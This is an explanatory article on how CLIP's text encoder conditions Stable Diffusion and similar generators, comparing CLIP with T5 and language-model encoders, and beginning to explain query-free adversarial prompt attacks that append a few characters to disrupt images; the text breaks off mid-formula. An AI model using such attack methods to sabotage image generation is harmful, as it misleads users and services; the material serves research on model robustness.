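# CLIP as the text encoder of text-to-image models, and adversarial attacks on it

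## What is CLIP, and how does its text encoder steer an image generator?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021 for research on recognising images. One network turns images into lists of numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. Many text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion (2022), use the text network to convert the user's prompt into the numbers that guide image generation.

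Stable Diffusion's drawing network receives only those numbers, not the prompt itself. A small change of wording can therefore alter the picture in ways that a person reading the prompt would not expect. Researchers have built methods for finding such changes, called adversarial attacks. How the attacks work, and how much of the problem comes from CLIP, depends on details of how CLIP was trained and how the drawing network uses its output.

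### How CLIP learned to match pictures with captions

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the input's embedding. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. In ViT-L/14, the version whose text encoder went into Stable Diffusion, both are transformers, which are networks that treat the input as a sequence of pieces and pass information between the pieces. The pieces are squares of 14 by 14 pixels for the image encoder (256 of them in an image of 224 by 224) and words or parts of words for the text encoder. Each encoder's final output is a single vector of 768 numbers.

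Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. According to *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI ran 500,000 search queries, made up of common words, word pairs and names, and kept up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each. Outsiders cannot check the captions because OpenAI said in its model card, *clip vit large patch14*, that it would not release the dataset.

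Training consists of matching. The two encoders process a batch of $N$ pairs, the program scales every embedding to length 1, and it then compares every image in the batch with every caption. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Write $I_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $T_j$ for that of caption $j$, and $s$ for a multiplier, the logit scale. The probability that CLIP assigns to caption $j$ as the partner of image $i$ is

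$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(s\, I_i \cdot T_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s\, I_i \cdot T_k)}$$

and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(\text{caption } i \mid \text{image } i) + \log p(\text{image } i \mid \text{caption } i)\right].$$

The second term makes the same comparison in the other direction, from a given caption to the candidate images. Lowering the loss pulls each true pair together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, which is why the method is called "contrastive".

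Take a batch of two pairs, with these cosines:

| | "a bicycle" | "a mountain" |
|---|---|---|
| photo of a bicycle | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| photo of a mountain | 0.20 | 0.30 |

CLIP learns the logit scale $s$ with its other parameters, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. At that cap, the bicycle photo's two scores become 30 and 20, and the right caption gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-10})$, about 0.99995. The same cosines would give only 0.73 at a scale of 10 and 0.52 at a scale of 1. So at the cap, a difference of 0.10 between cosines, which can range from −1 to 1, is enough to make the right caption nearly certain when it has one rival.

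Real batches are much harder, since Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time. If the right caption had a cosine of 0.30 and all 32,767 wrong ones had exactly 0.20, the right caption's probability would fall to about 0.40, and the gap would have to grow to 0.15 to bring it back to 0.99. This case is artificial, since the scores of real captions vary, but it gives a sense of scale. Hessel and colleagues, working with a smaller version of CLIP, never observed a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and generally found values between roughly zero and 0.4. Within that narrow range, a shift of 0.05 is substantial, because at a scale of 100 it changes the odds between two captions by a factor of almost 150.

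### From a prompt to 77 vectors

Suppose a user types "A black bicycle against a brick wall". The text encoder works on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first splits the prompt into units called tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

The tokeniser first repairs broken characters, collapses repeated spaces and converts the text to lower case, so "A Black Bicycle" and "a black bicycle" come out identical. Next it splits the text into runs of letters, single digits and runs of punctuation. It then applies byte-pair encoding to each of these pieces, which starts as separate characters with an end-of-word mark on the last one. The tokeniser repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that ranks highest in a list of merges, until no remaining pair is on the list. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare or misspelt word stays split into several.

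Each of the seven words in the bicycle prompt is common enough to be a single token. The tokeniser adds a start marker and an end marker, which makes nine tokens. In a published example from *instant_clip_tokenizer*, a reimplementation of OpenAI's tokeniser, "Hi there" becomes the numbers 49406, 1883, 997 and 49407. The first and last are the markers.

Those markers are the last entries in the vocabulary, which is numbered from zero and therefore holds 49,408 tokens. Radford and colleagues give 49,152 in the body of their paper and 49,408 in its appendix. OpenAI's code lists each of the 256 basic byte symbols twice, once for use inside a word and once for the end of a word, and counting them only once gives the smaller figure.

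Sources also differ on the maximum length. The paper gives it as 76 tokens, but the released models all use 77, as does OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*, a copy of OpenAI's tokeniser in an open-source vision library. The two markers leave 75 tokens for the user's prompt, and image generators usually cut off anything beyond that. The bicycle prompt takes up only nine of the 77 places, markers included, so the generator fills the other 68 with padding tokens.

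The encoder looks up each of the 77 tokens in a table to get a row of 768 numbers, then adds a second row that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. A head lets each position gather information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes for each prompt. The output is still 77 vectors of 768 numbers, one per token, but each now reflects some of the surrounding tokens.

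CLIP's text encoder is causal, which means each position can gather information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "bicycle" can therefore carry the colour, but the vector at "black" carries nothing about a bicycle, because "bicycle" comes later. The start marker has nothing before it, so its vector is the same for every prompt. An edit to the prompt can change only the vectors from the edited position onward. If the user adds "at night" after "wall", the vectors of the start marker and the seven original words stay exactly the same, and only the 69 positions from the ninth onward can change. If the user replaces the opening "A" with "The", every vector except the start marker's can change.

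The end-of-text marker comes after all the words, so its vector can draw on the whole prompt. CLIP normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix to obtain the pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the prompt. The pooled embedding is the $T$ in the loss above, and the loss uses no other output of the text encoder. CLIP's training therefore never directly checked whether the final vectors at words such as "bicycle" or "wall" were good descriptions of anything. These vectors are still far from arbitrary, because they come from the same weights as the vector at the end marker, and information from the words has to pass through earlier layers to reach that marker.

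Stable Diffusion uses those vectors. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the model, the generator takes the "non-pooled output" of a fixed CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder. This output is the full table of 77 rows and 768 columns, and the summary at the end marker is one of those rows.

### From the vectors to a picture

Stable Diffusion generates images with a denoiser, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step. Its design follows *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to reduce the computation this kind of generation needs. The denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on pixels. A separate pair of networks, an autoencoder, compresses images into latents and expands latents back into images. In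 Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 each, so a 512 by 512 image with three colour values per pixel becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell. The denoiser therefore processes 48 times fewer numbers.

To train it, the program takes the latent $z$ of a training image, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$, and asks the denoiser to work out which noise went in. With $z_t$ for the noisy latent, $y$ for the caption and $\tau(y)$ for the caption's vectors, the loss is

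$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right],$$

the average squared error of the denoiser's guess $\epsilon_\theta$. The caption helps because it narrows down what could be underneath the noise. A smudge in the middle of a very noisy latent is easier to resolve when the text mentions a bicycle.

Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder $\tau$ together with the denoiser, so that each could adapt to the other. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used CLIP's pretrained text encoder and kept it frozen, so the denoiser had to learn to use the vectors CLIP already produced.

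The generator starts a new picture from a latent of pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of the estimated noise. These steps repeat, 50 times in the evaluations CompVis describes, and the autoencoder then expands the finished latent into pixels. The same prompt gives different pictures with different starting noise, so testing the effect of a change in wording requires keeping the starting noise fixed or comparing many pictures.

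The text enters at every one of these steps, through layers that perform cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's current description of the picture, with one vector per region, $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key vector, and the three $W$ are learned matrices. Each region of the picture has a query, which is a row of $Q$. Each of the 77 text positions has a key, which is a row of $K$, and a value, which is a row of $V$. The layer takes the dot product of a region's query with every key, divides the results by $\sqrt{d}$, and applies the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that add up to 1. The region then receives the weighted average of the values.

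Considering only three tokens, a region near the middle of the image might have scores of 3 for "bicycle", 1 for "brick" and 0 for "wall". Softmax converts these into weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the region draws mostly on the value vector for "bicycle". A region near the edge might give more weight to "brick" and "wall" instead. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey of image generators, describes the result as a soft alignment between text and image that determines which parts of the text influence each region.

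Both the keys and the values come from CLIP's vectors. A disturbance in the vector at "bicycle" can therefore change the key, so that the regions that should have become a bicycle give their weight to other tokens, or change the value, so that the right regions receive the wrong content. Because the weights add up to 1, a token that attracts more weight also takes it away from the others, even when their vectors have not changed.

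The 68 padding positions can also affect the image. Language models normally mask padding so that it has no effect, but *Padding Tone* (2025) points out that text-to-image models can use padding tokens like any others. The study replaces the vectors of the prompt's words with clean padding vectors, produced without a prompt, and checks whether the image still resembles the prompt. It then does the reverse, keeping the word vectors and replacing the padding with clean padding. Across six models, it identifies two scenarios in which padding contributes to the image, one in the text encoder and one in the denoising process. In a causal encoder like CLIP's, every padding position comes after the last word, so each of the 68 can hold information about the entire prompt. A few characters at the end of a short prompt can therefore affect most of the vectors that the denoiser uses.

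### Guidance, and why it magnifies small changes

Cross-attention alone tends to follow the prompt loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* as a way to trade variety for fidelity. During training, the program sometimes drops the caption, so a single denoiser learns to estimate noise both with and without text. CompVis dropped the caption 10% of the time for the later versions of Stable Diffusion v1. When generating an image, the denoiser makes both estimates at every step, as the sampling loop in the tutorial *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* shows. The program then combines them.

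Ho and Salimans write the combination as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$, where "cond" stands for the estimate with the prompt and "uncond" for the one without. Another form, which appears for instance in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022), is easier to interpret:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + g\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}).$$

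The two agree if $g = 1 + w$, which can confuse anyone comparing settings between papers. The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution, which $g$ amplifies. CompVis' example code sets $g$ to 7.5, equivalent to $w = 6.5$ in Ho and Salimans' notation.

Now change the prompt a little and leave the noisy latent as it is. The estimate without text stays the same, so it cancels when one subtracts the two guided results:

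$$\tilde\epsilon' - \tilde\epsilon = g\,(\epsilon'_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{cond}}).$$

Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the estimate is 0.10 without text, 0.14 with the original prompt, and 0.12 with the altered prompt. The estimates for the two prompts differ by 0.02. With a weight of 7.5, the guided estimates are 0.40 and 0.25, which differ by 0.15.

This calculation covers a single step. From the second step on, the two drawings start from different latents, so the estimates without text also diverge, and the final pictures may differ by much more or much less than the factor of 7.5 suggests. Guidance doesn't favour the attacker in particular, because it multiplies the legitimate content of the prompt by the same 7.5. In the example, the altered prompt halves the text's contribution, from 0.04 to 0.02, with or without guidance. But guidance makes the drawing depend heavily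 on the text vectors, whether or not they are right, so an error that a loosely guided generator might have smoothed over is more likely to appear in the picture.

### The CLIP score

To tell whether an altered prompt has spoiled a picture, researchers usually use CLIP to measure how well the picture matches a text, which avoids having to ask people about thousands of images. They feed the picture to CLIP's image encoder and the text to its text encoder. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings is the CLIP score.

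Hessel and colleagues introduced this measure for judging image captions. They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption and rescale the cosine to $2.5 \cdot \max(\cos, 0)$, so that 0.30 becomes 0.75. Papers on image generation often report the plain cosine, or the cosine times 100, so one has to check which is meant before comparing figures. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still includes the measure among its metrics for machine-written descriptions of traffic scenes.

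Hessel and colleagues compared CLIP's score for how well a caption fits an image with 17,000 expert ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.512. The correlation was 0.449 for SPICE, an established measure that, unlike CLIP's score, needs human-written captions for comparison. They also tested captions in which one noun phrase had been replaced with a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The true caption scored higher than the false one in 87.2% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. That is a strong result for a measure not trained for the task, but about one swap in eight went undetected, and many attacks aim to swap an object.

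The score uses the pooled embedding, while Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at all 77 positions. Changing the prompt can therefore have a small effect on the pooled embedding and a large effect on those vectors, or the reverse. An image's score against the original prompt is still informative because it depends on the generated image. The similarity between two prompts' embeddings is a weaker guide because it only predicts what the denoiser will do.

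### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually only slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The idea comes from image recognition, where pixel changes too faint for people to notice can make a network mistake one object for another. Ho and Salimans had this problem in mind when they designed their guidance method. The earlier method steered the denoiser with an image classifier, and they noted that this could be interpreted as an adversarial attack on the classifier, which might raise the classifier's scores without improving the pictures.

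An adversarial prompt is one that somebody has altered so that a text-to-image model draws something other than what the original prompt describes. A small change is harder to define for text than for images, because a letter can't be changed faintly. Researchers therefore set their own rules. They may, for example, let the attacker add five characters, allow only real words, or require that the meaning stay the same for a human reader. These rules differ a good deal in how much change they allow, and so do the resulting attacks.

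Ordinary failures do not count as successful attacks. CompVis says Stable Diffusion does poorly on prompts that specify how objects are arranged, such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere". If the generator already gets such a prompt wrong, a wrong image from an altered version is weak evidence that the alteration caused the failure.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any change to the picture. For the bicycle prompt, the result could be a mountain or a meaningless pattern. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one specific change, such as removing the bicycle but leaving the wall, adding a dog, or turning the bicycle into a boat. Targeted attacks are generally harder because far fewer pictures count as a success.

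They also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Gradients indicate which token replacements are worth trying, since the attacker cannot test all of the about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token endings that a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens allows. An attacker with black-box access can only submit prompts and look at the pictures, as any customer of a commercial image service can.

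OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so an attacker may have white-box access to the text encoder of a generator whose other parts are secret. The attacker can then prepare a query-free attack, which uses only the text encoder and does not run the image generator. This takes much less computation. Generating one picture at 50 steps with guidance takes 100 estimates from the denoiser, whereas testing one candidate prompt takes a single pass through a 12-layer text encoder. However, the attack may fail, since a large shift in CLIP's output does not guarantee that the denoiser will produce a different image.

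## Why did image generators adopt CLIP's text encoder?

CLIP was first used in image generation to evaluate images from outside the generator, and its text encoder became a standard part of generators only about a year and a half later. In the meantime, several teams trained their own text encoders. Stable Diffusion's developers dropped that approach in 2022 and adopted CLIP's encoder, which was small, free and ready to use. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether it was also the best encoder available.

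### From outside judge to built-in component

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021 together with DALL-E, its first text-to-image model. DALL-E processed each prompt with its own network and generated hundreds of candidate images. OpenAI used CLIP only to rank these images and select the best.

Other people soon used CLIP to steer the drawing as well. The best-known method, VQGAN-CLIP, pairs CLIP with VQGAN, a network that turns a grid of codes into a picture but takes no text input. The program decodes random codes into a picture, computes the picture's CLIP score against the prompt, and uses gradients to adjust the codes so that the score rises. It repeats this hundreds of times. The method needs no further training because both networks are already trained. However, gradients can raise the score without improving the picture. VQGAN-CLIP therefore scores many random crops and distortions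 of the picture at once, since a pattern that exploits a quirk of CLIP in one crop often fails in the others.

OpenAI compared this kind of steering, which uses CLIP's gradients, with classifier-free guidance in GLIDE, a diffusion model from December 2021. Human raters preferred the pictures made with classifier-free guidance, which weakened the case for CLIP as an outside guide. GLIDE also didn't use CLIP's text encoder. OpenAI instead trained a text transformer of about 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch, together with the denoiser.

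The first text-to-image latent diffusion model, from the same month, also had a text transformer trained from scratch. CompVis trained the whole model, which had 1.45 billion parameters, on LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned images. CLIP still influenced this model indirectly, because LAION, the non-profit that built the dataset, had used CLIP scores to discard images that matched their captions poorly.

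DALL-E 2, which OpenAI published in April 2022, made CLIP part of the generator. One network, the prior, converts the caption and its CLIP text embedding into a CLIP image embedding, and a second network draws a picture from that embedding. The picture therefore depends heavily on a single vector. OpenAI's team noticed that DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at matching colours to objects, and *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem with prompts such as "A yellow book and a red vase".

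Saharia and colleagues introduced Imagen, Google's diffusion model, in May 2022. They froze the weights of a pretrained text encoder and trained only the networks that generate images. They used the encoder from T5-XXL, a Google language model. This encoder has about 4.6 billion parameters, and Google trained it on text alone. They also tested CLIP's text encoder in the same role.

Stable Diffusion followed in August 2022. In its model card, CompVis describes the text encoder as fixed and pretrained, "(CLIP ViT-L/14) as suggested in the Imagen paper", and the notes that accompany the code include the phrase "Similar to Google's Imagen". Stable Diffusion resembles Imagen in using a frozen encoder, but not in using CLIP. Google chose T5-XXL for Imagen, and as described below, its raters preferred that encoder to the version of CLIP that CompVis adopted.

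CompVis's earlier latent diffusion model also influenced Imagen. Saharia and colleagues cite it for their use of cross-attention, which gives the denoiser one vector per token. They compared this with two ways of condensing the prompt into a single vector, and both gave noticeably worse results. Stable Diffusion kept the design, so its denoiser receives all 77 vectors from CLIP, even though OpenAI trained CLIP to summarize the text in one.

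Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, kept a denoiser of nearly the same size but replaced the encoder with ViT-H/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. Unlike OpenAI, LAION had trained its version on public data. The denoiser uses the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer. The choice of layer seems to matter little, although the final layer is closest to the matching loss and might be expected to be too specialised for generating images. In *DiT-Air*, a study from Apple, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained generators on different layers of a 24-layer CLIP text encoder. Generators using layers 23 and 24 scored 70.6 and 70.4 on a test of prompt-following, and one using layer 6 scored 68.4.

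SDXL, from July 2023, has two CLIP text encoders: the ViT-L/14 used in Stable Diffusion 1, with 123 million parameters, and OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG/14, with 694 million. Chen and colleagues label the larger one "g" in their list of model sizes, but the parameter count is that of bigG. SDXL joins the two outputs at each of the 77 positions, giving 768 + 1,280 = 2,048 numbers per position. It also passes the larger encoder's pooled embedding to the denoiser along with the step number, so a change in that embedding can affect the picture directly, which it can't do in Stable Diffusion 1.

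### What CLIP had to offer

CLIP learned from captions, which are similar to text-to-image prompts, and its training rewarded it for extracting whatever distinguishes one picture from another. Saharia and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect its text embeddings to suit image generation. This is plausible, but the evidence on whether training with images improves a text encoder is mixed.

Some of that evidence comes from large language models, which exist in text-only versions and in versions with additional training on images. *GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on telling true from false statements about a caption. A small network was trained on top of each frozen encoder to summarise its output, and the test was whether the true statement came out closest to the caption. With 8 billion parameters, the language model Qwen3 scored 55.8% in its text-only version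 and 56.8% in the version trained with images. The difference was smaller with 32 billion parameters, and with 4 billion the two versions were level. Chen and colleagues trained complete generators instead. A text-only language model scored 72.6 on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in the picture, and a version trained with images scored 70.0. The version trained with images was slightly ahead on a second benchmark. Image training doesn't seem to help a large language model much, but it may matter more for a small encoder such as CLIP's, which has much less general knowledge of language.

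The small size of CLIP's text encoder is the reason with the clearest practical effect. According to CompVis, Stable Diffusion 1 has 860 million parameters in the denoiser and 123 million in the text encoder, and runs on a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory. Many people had such a card at home in 2022. T5-XXL's encoder is 37 times the size of CLIP's and more than five times the size of Stable Diffusion's denoiser. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 9.2 gigabytes, against about 0.25 for CLIP's. Because the encoder runs only once per prompt, a program can load it, compute the embeddings, and remove it from memory before generating the image. But this workaround makes the software slower and more awkward, and CLIP's encoder didn't need it.

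A frozen encoder also lets developers compute all the text embeddings before training begins, because the vectors for a given caption never change and can be stored and reused. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this for 46 million captions in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. CompVis doesn't mention doing it, and it would not have saved much with CLIP, whose encoder takes little compute to run again each time. Storing a table of 77 by 768 numbers takes about 118 kilobytes at two bytes each, so the 170 million captions in one of Stable Diffusion's training sets would have filled 20 terabytes. Computing embeddings in advance saves far more with a large encoder like T5-XXL. This is a good argument for freezing the encoder, but if anything it makes CLIP's small size less important during training. Users still need the encoder on their own machines, because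 their prompts are new.

CLIP's permissive licence also mattered. OpenAI released the code and weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial products. (OpenAI's model card describes any deployment as out of scope, but that is advice, not a licence term.) OpenAI released ViT-L/14 in January 2022, a month after the first latent diffusion paper, so CompVis could not have used this version in its earlier model. The licence doesn't explain the choice of CLIP over T5 either, because Google had also released T5 under a permissive licence. Google did withhold Imagen: Saharia and colleagues published neither code nor a public demo, citing the risk of misuse and the content of their training data. Anyone who wanted an open model of this kind had to build one, and could use either CLIP or T5 as the encoder.

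After Stable Diffusion, the reuse of existing models also favored CLIP. A denoiser is trained to use the vectors of one particular encoder, so changing the encoder generally means training the denoiser again. CompVis puts the training of Stable Diffusion 1 at 150,000 A100 GPU-hours. Even the much shorter training runs that Wang and colleagues used to compare encoders took about a week each on 32 A100s, or roughly 5,400 GPU-hours. Because training took this much compute, few developers tried several encoders. Li and colleagues write that early work on diffusion models largely overlooked the text encoder, and Wang and colleagues still called its effect on image quality "largely unexplored" in 2025. Later systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX added T5-XXL but also kept CLIP's ViT-L/14.

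Of these reasons, I expect small size mattered most in the choice of CLIP over T5-XXL, since both could be frozen and both had open licences. This is an inference, because CompVis did not publish a comparison of the two.

### Was CLIP the best encoder available?

Saharia and colleagues ran the earliest of the large comparisons, before Stable Diffusion came out. They trained the same small denoiser, with 300 million parameters and 64-by-64-pixel pictures, on the outputs of several frozen encoders, including CLIP ViT-L/14, two sizes of the language model BERT, and five sizes of T5. They then generated pictures for captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and measured the CLIP score and FID. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. CLIP and T5-XXL performed about equally well.

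COCO captions are mostly simple, so the team also wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories, such as colours, counting, spatial positions and rare words. The small models did badly on it, and the team trained new ones with a billion parameters for this test. Each category had 25 raters, who saw eight pictures from each model and chose the set that better represented the prompt, or said they were indifferent. The raters preferred T5-XXL to CLIP in all 11 categories.

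The tie on COCO may overstate how well CLIP works as a text encoder, because CLIP scores can favor generators built on CLIP. In *SelfEval*, Rambhatla and Misra (2023) compared two latent diffusion models, one with the text encoder of ViT-L/14 and the other with that of OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. On three sets of prompts, each model outscored the other when the scores were computed with the CLIP model that supplied its text encoder. They hypothesize that the generated images retain traces of the encoder. The bias has limits, since a T5-based generator sometimes got a higher CLIP score than a CLIP-based one in the same paper.

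Rambhatla and Misra, at Meta, also asked people to compare generators with the two kinds of encoder. Among models that draw in a compressed latent space, the one with T5 won on all five skills tested, by 140 votes to 14 for giving objects the right attributes and by 140 to 11 for counting. Among models that draw pixels directly, the one with T5 won on four skills but lost on shapes, 30 votes to 7. These results fit with Google's, but they are weaker evidence about the encoders because the models also differed in other ways. The latent model with CLIP was a public one with different training data, and the two pixel models differed in design and size (4.2 billion parameters with CLIP and 7.5 billion with T5).

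The Apple study points the other way. Chen and colleagues trained a denoiser with 321 million parameters on 1.5 billion images, changing only the text encoder. They compared T5-XXL with a text-only language model of 2.8 billion parameters and a CLIP text encoder of 335 million, the last two developed at Apple. Higher is better in every row except FID:

| Measure | CLIP | Language model | T5-XXL |
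|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.704 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
| T2I-CompBench (combinations of objects and attributes) | 51.4 | 48.6 | 48.0 |
| CLIP score (×100) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PickScore (predicted human preference) | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.58 | 5.57 | 5.46 |
| FID | 16.0 | 16.0 | 17.5 |

CLIP beat T5-XXL on every measure here with about a fourteenth of the parameters. The language model scored highest only on GenEval. The CLIP score and PickScore may favor CLIP, since both come from CLIP models. GenEval relies mainly on an object detector, so CLIP's lead over T5-XXL there is more convincing.

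Unlike Stable Diffusion's CLIP, Apple's is bidirectional, so each position can draw on the words after it as well as those before it. Chen and colleagues also trained a causal version, which works like OpenAI's. The two versions were almost identical at recognising and retrieving images, but the causal one had a smaller lead over T5-XXL on GenEval. It scored 0.683, which was 0.030 ahead of T5-XXL, while the bidirectional one was 0.051 ahead. Reading in both directions therefore explains part of CLIP's lead but not most of it.

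The language model's scores depend on which of its layers the denoiser uses. The table shows its scores with the last layer. When Chen and colleagues combined two earlier layers instead, its scores rose to 0.730 on GenEval and 50.7 on T2I-CompBench, close to CLIP's 51.4 on T2I-CompBench. They used both CLIP and the language model in their largest generator.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA reached nearly the opposite conclusion about CLIP. They trained 27 generators using 12 text encoders, all with a denoiser of about 870 million parameters in the style of Stable Diffusion 2. They tested the generators on GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts that involve skills such as counting, comparison and negation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, gave each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the prompt. The average score was 0.622 with CLIP ViT-H/14 and 0.741 with T5-XXL. Repeated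 runs varied by only about 0.004, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

CLIP did worst on prompts where the wording matters most, which require telling similar things apart, such as a gorilla and a mechanical monkey. It scored 0.425 on these, while T5-XXL scored 0.675. On prompts about scenes, CLIP scored 0.731 and T5-XXL scored 0.809.

The modern language models in the study are decoder-only, meaning that they were trained to predict each token from the ones before it. All of them scored below T5-XXL when the denoiser received only the last layer's output. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.675. The last layer specialises in predicting the next token, which is not what a denoiser needs. Bringing all the layers to a common scale and averaging them raised Mistral-7B's score to 0.769. With the same averaging, a version of Google's Gemma 2 adapted to produce embeddings scored highest of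 the encoders tested, at 0.789.

Size alone doesn't account for CLIP's low score. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 reached only 0.640 from its last layer, barely more than CLIP, which has less than a fifth as many parameters. A 7-billion-parameter encoder scored lower than CLIP, at 0.482. CLIP does rather well for its size, even in the study least favourable to it.

### Why the comparisons disagree

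All three teams used T5-XXL, but almost everything else differed:

| | Saharia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 123 million parameters | Apple's own, 335 million | ViT-H/14, 354 million |
| Training captions | mostly from the web | 90% machine-written | expanded by a language model |
| Main test | DrawBench | GenEval | GenAI-Bench |
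| Judge | people | mainly an object detector | GPT-4o |
| Result | T5-XXL preferred in all 11 categories | CLIP 0.704, T5-XXL 0.653 | CLIP 0.622, T5-XXL 0.741 |

"CLIP" refers to a different network in each column. Google tested the encoder from Stable Diffusion 1, NVIDIA tested the type used in Stable Diffusion 2, and Apple tested a newer one trained on Apple's own data. A CLIP encoder trained on better captions could well beat T5-XXL even if OpenAI's does not. None of the teams trained its generator with another team's CLIP, so nobody has isolated the effect of the choice of CLIP encoder.

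The tests also measure different abilities. GenEval prompts are short and formulaic, such as "a photo of two bicycles", so an encoder that is good at matching captions to images has most of what it needs for them. DrawBench and GenAI-Bench contain more prompts that depend on grammar and logic, which should favor a language model. This difference can't fully explain the results, because Apple's CLIP also won on T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects and attributes.

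Prompt length put CLIP at a further disadvantage in the NVIDIA study. Wang and colleagues had a language model expand each test prompt to between 15 and 80 words, to resemble the long captions in their training data. One expanded prompt, about a vine with a single red tomato, has 59 words and 11 punctuation marks, so it fills at least 70 of CLIP's 75 token positions for text. An 80-word prompt would lose its ending, but this would mostly be added detail, because they told the language model to put the original prompt first. The denoiser trained with CLIP also had to learn from captions that were sometimes cut off. Wang and colleagues list the token limit among the likely causes of CLIP's low score, along with its small size and weaker understanding of language.

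The size of the gap between CLIP and T5-XXL depends on which model judges the images. The gap was 0.119 with GPT-4o, but it shrank to 0.034 when Wang and colleagues scored the same generators with the benchmark's original judge, a smaller model called CLIP-FlanT5, which gave CLIP 0.761 and T5-XXL 0.795. They consider GPT-4o closer to human perception and better at separating similar models. T5-XXL scored higher with both judges, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gap.

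The denoisers could also play a part. Stable Diffusion's denoiser uses the text vectors through cross-attention, without changing them. Apple's denoiser is a transformer that processes text and image together and updates the text vectors in every layer. It can therefore do some of the language processing itself, which might make up for a weaker encoder. It also receives a pooled embedding, which CLIP learned to produce and T5 did not. The pooled embedding may not matter much. When Wang and colleagues added one for two of their language models, the average score stayed the same for one and fell slightly for the other, though they didn't try it with CLIP.

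Ratings by humans and by GPT-4o both favour T5-XXL over the encoders used in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 on difficult prompts. CLIP's general training method is probably not the cause, because Apple found that a newer encoder trained in the same general way did better than T5-XXL at a fraction of its size. CompVis gave up some accuracy on complicated prompts in exchange for a model that people could run at home.

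None of these teams tested prompts deliberately altered to mislead the generator. The closest thing is DrawBench's category of misspelt prompts, such as "Tcennis rpacket". Google's raters preferred T5-XXL to CLIP there too, but nobody selected those misspellings for their effect on a particular encoder, whereas an attacker can search for the few characters that do the most damage.

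## How can a few stray characters change the image?

*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) adds up to five characters to the end of a prompt, chosen to move CLIP's embedding as far as possible from the original. The search for these characters doesn't run the denoiser. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they lowered the mean CLIP score from 0.277 to 0.203, while random characters lowered it only to 0.271. A later attack did more damage by also changing characters inside the words.

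### Searching for an ending

Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the prompt with the added characters, and $\tau$ for the text encoder. The program looks for

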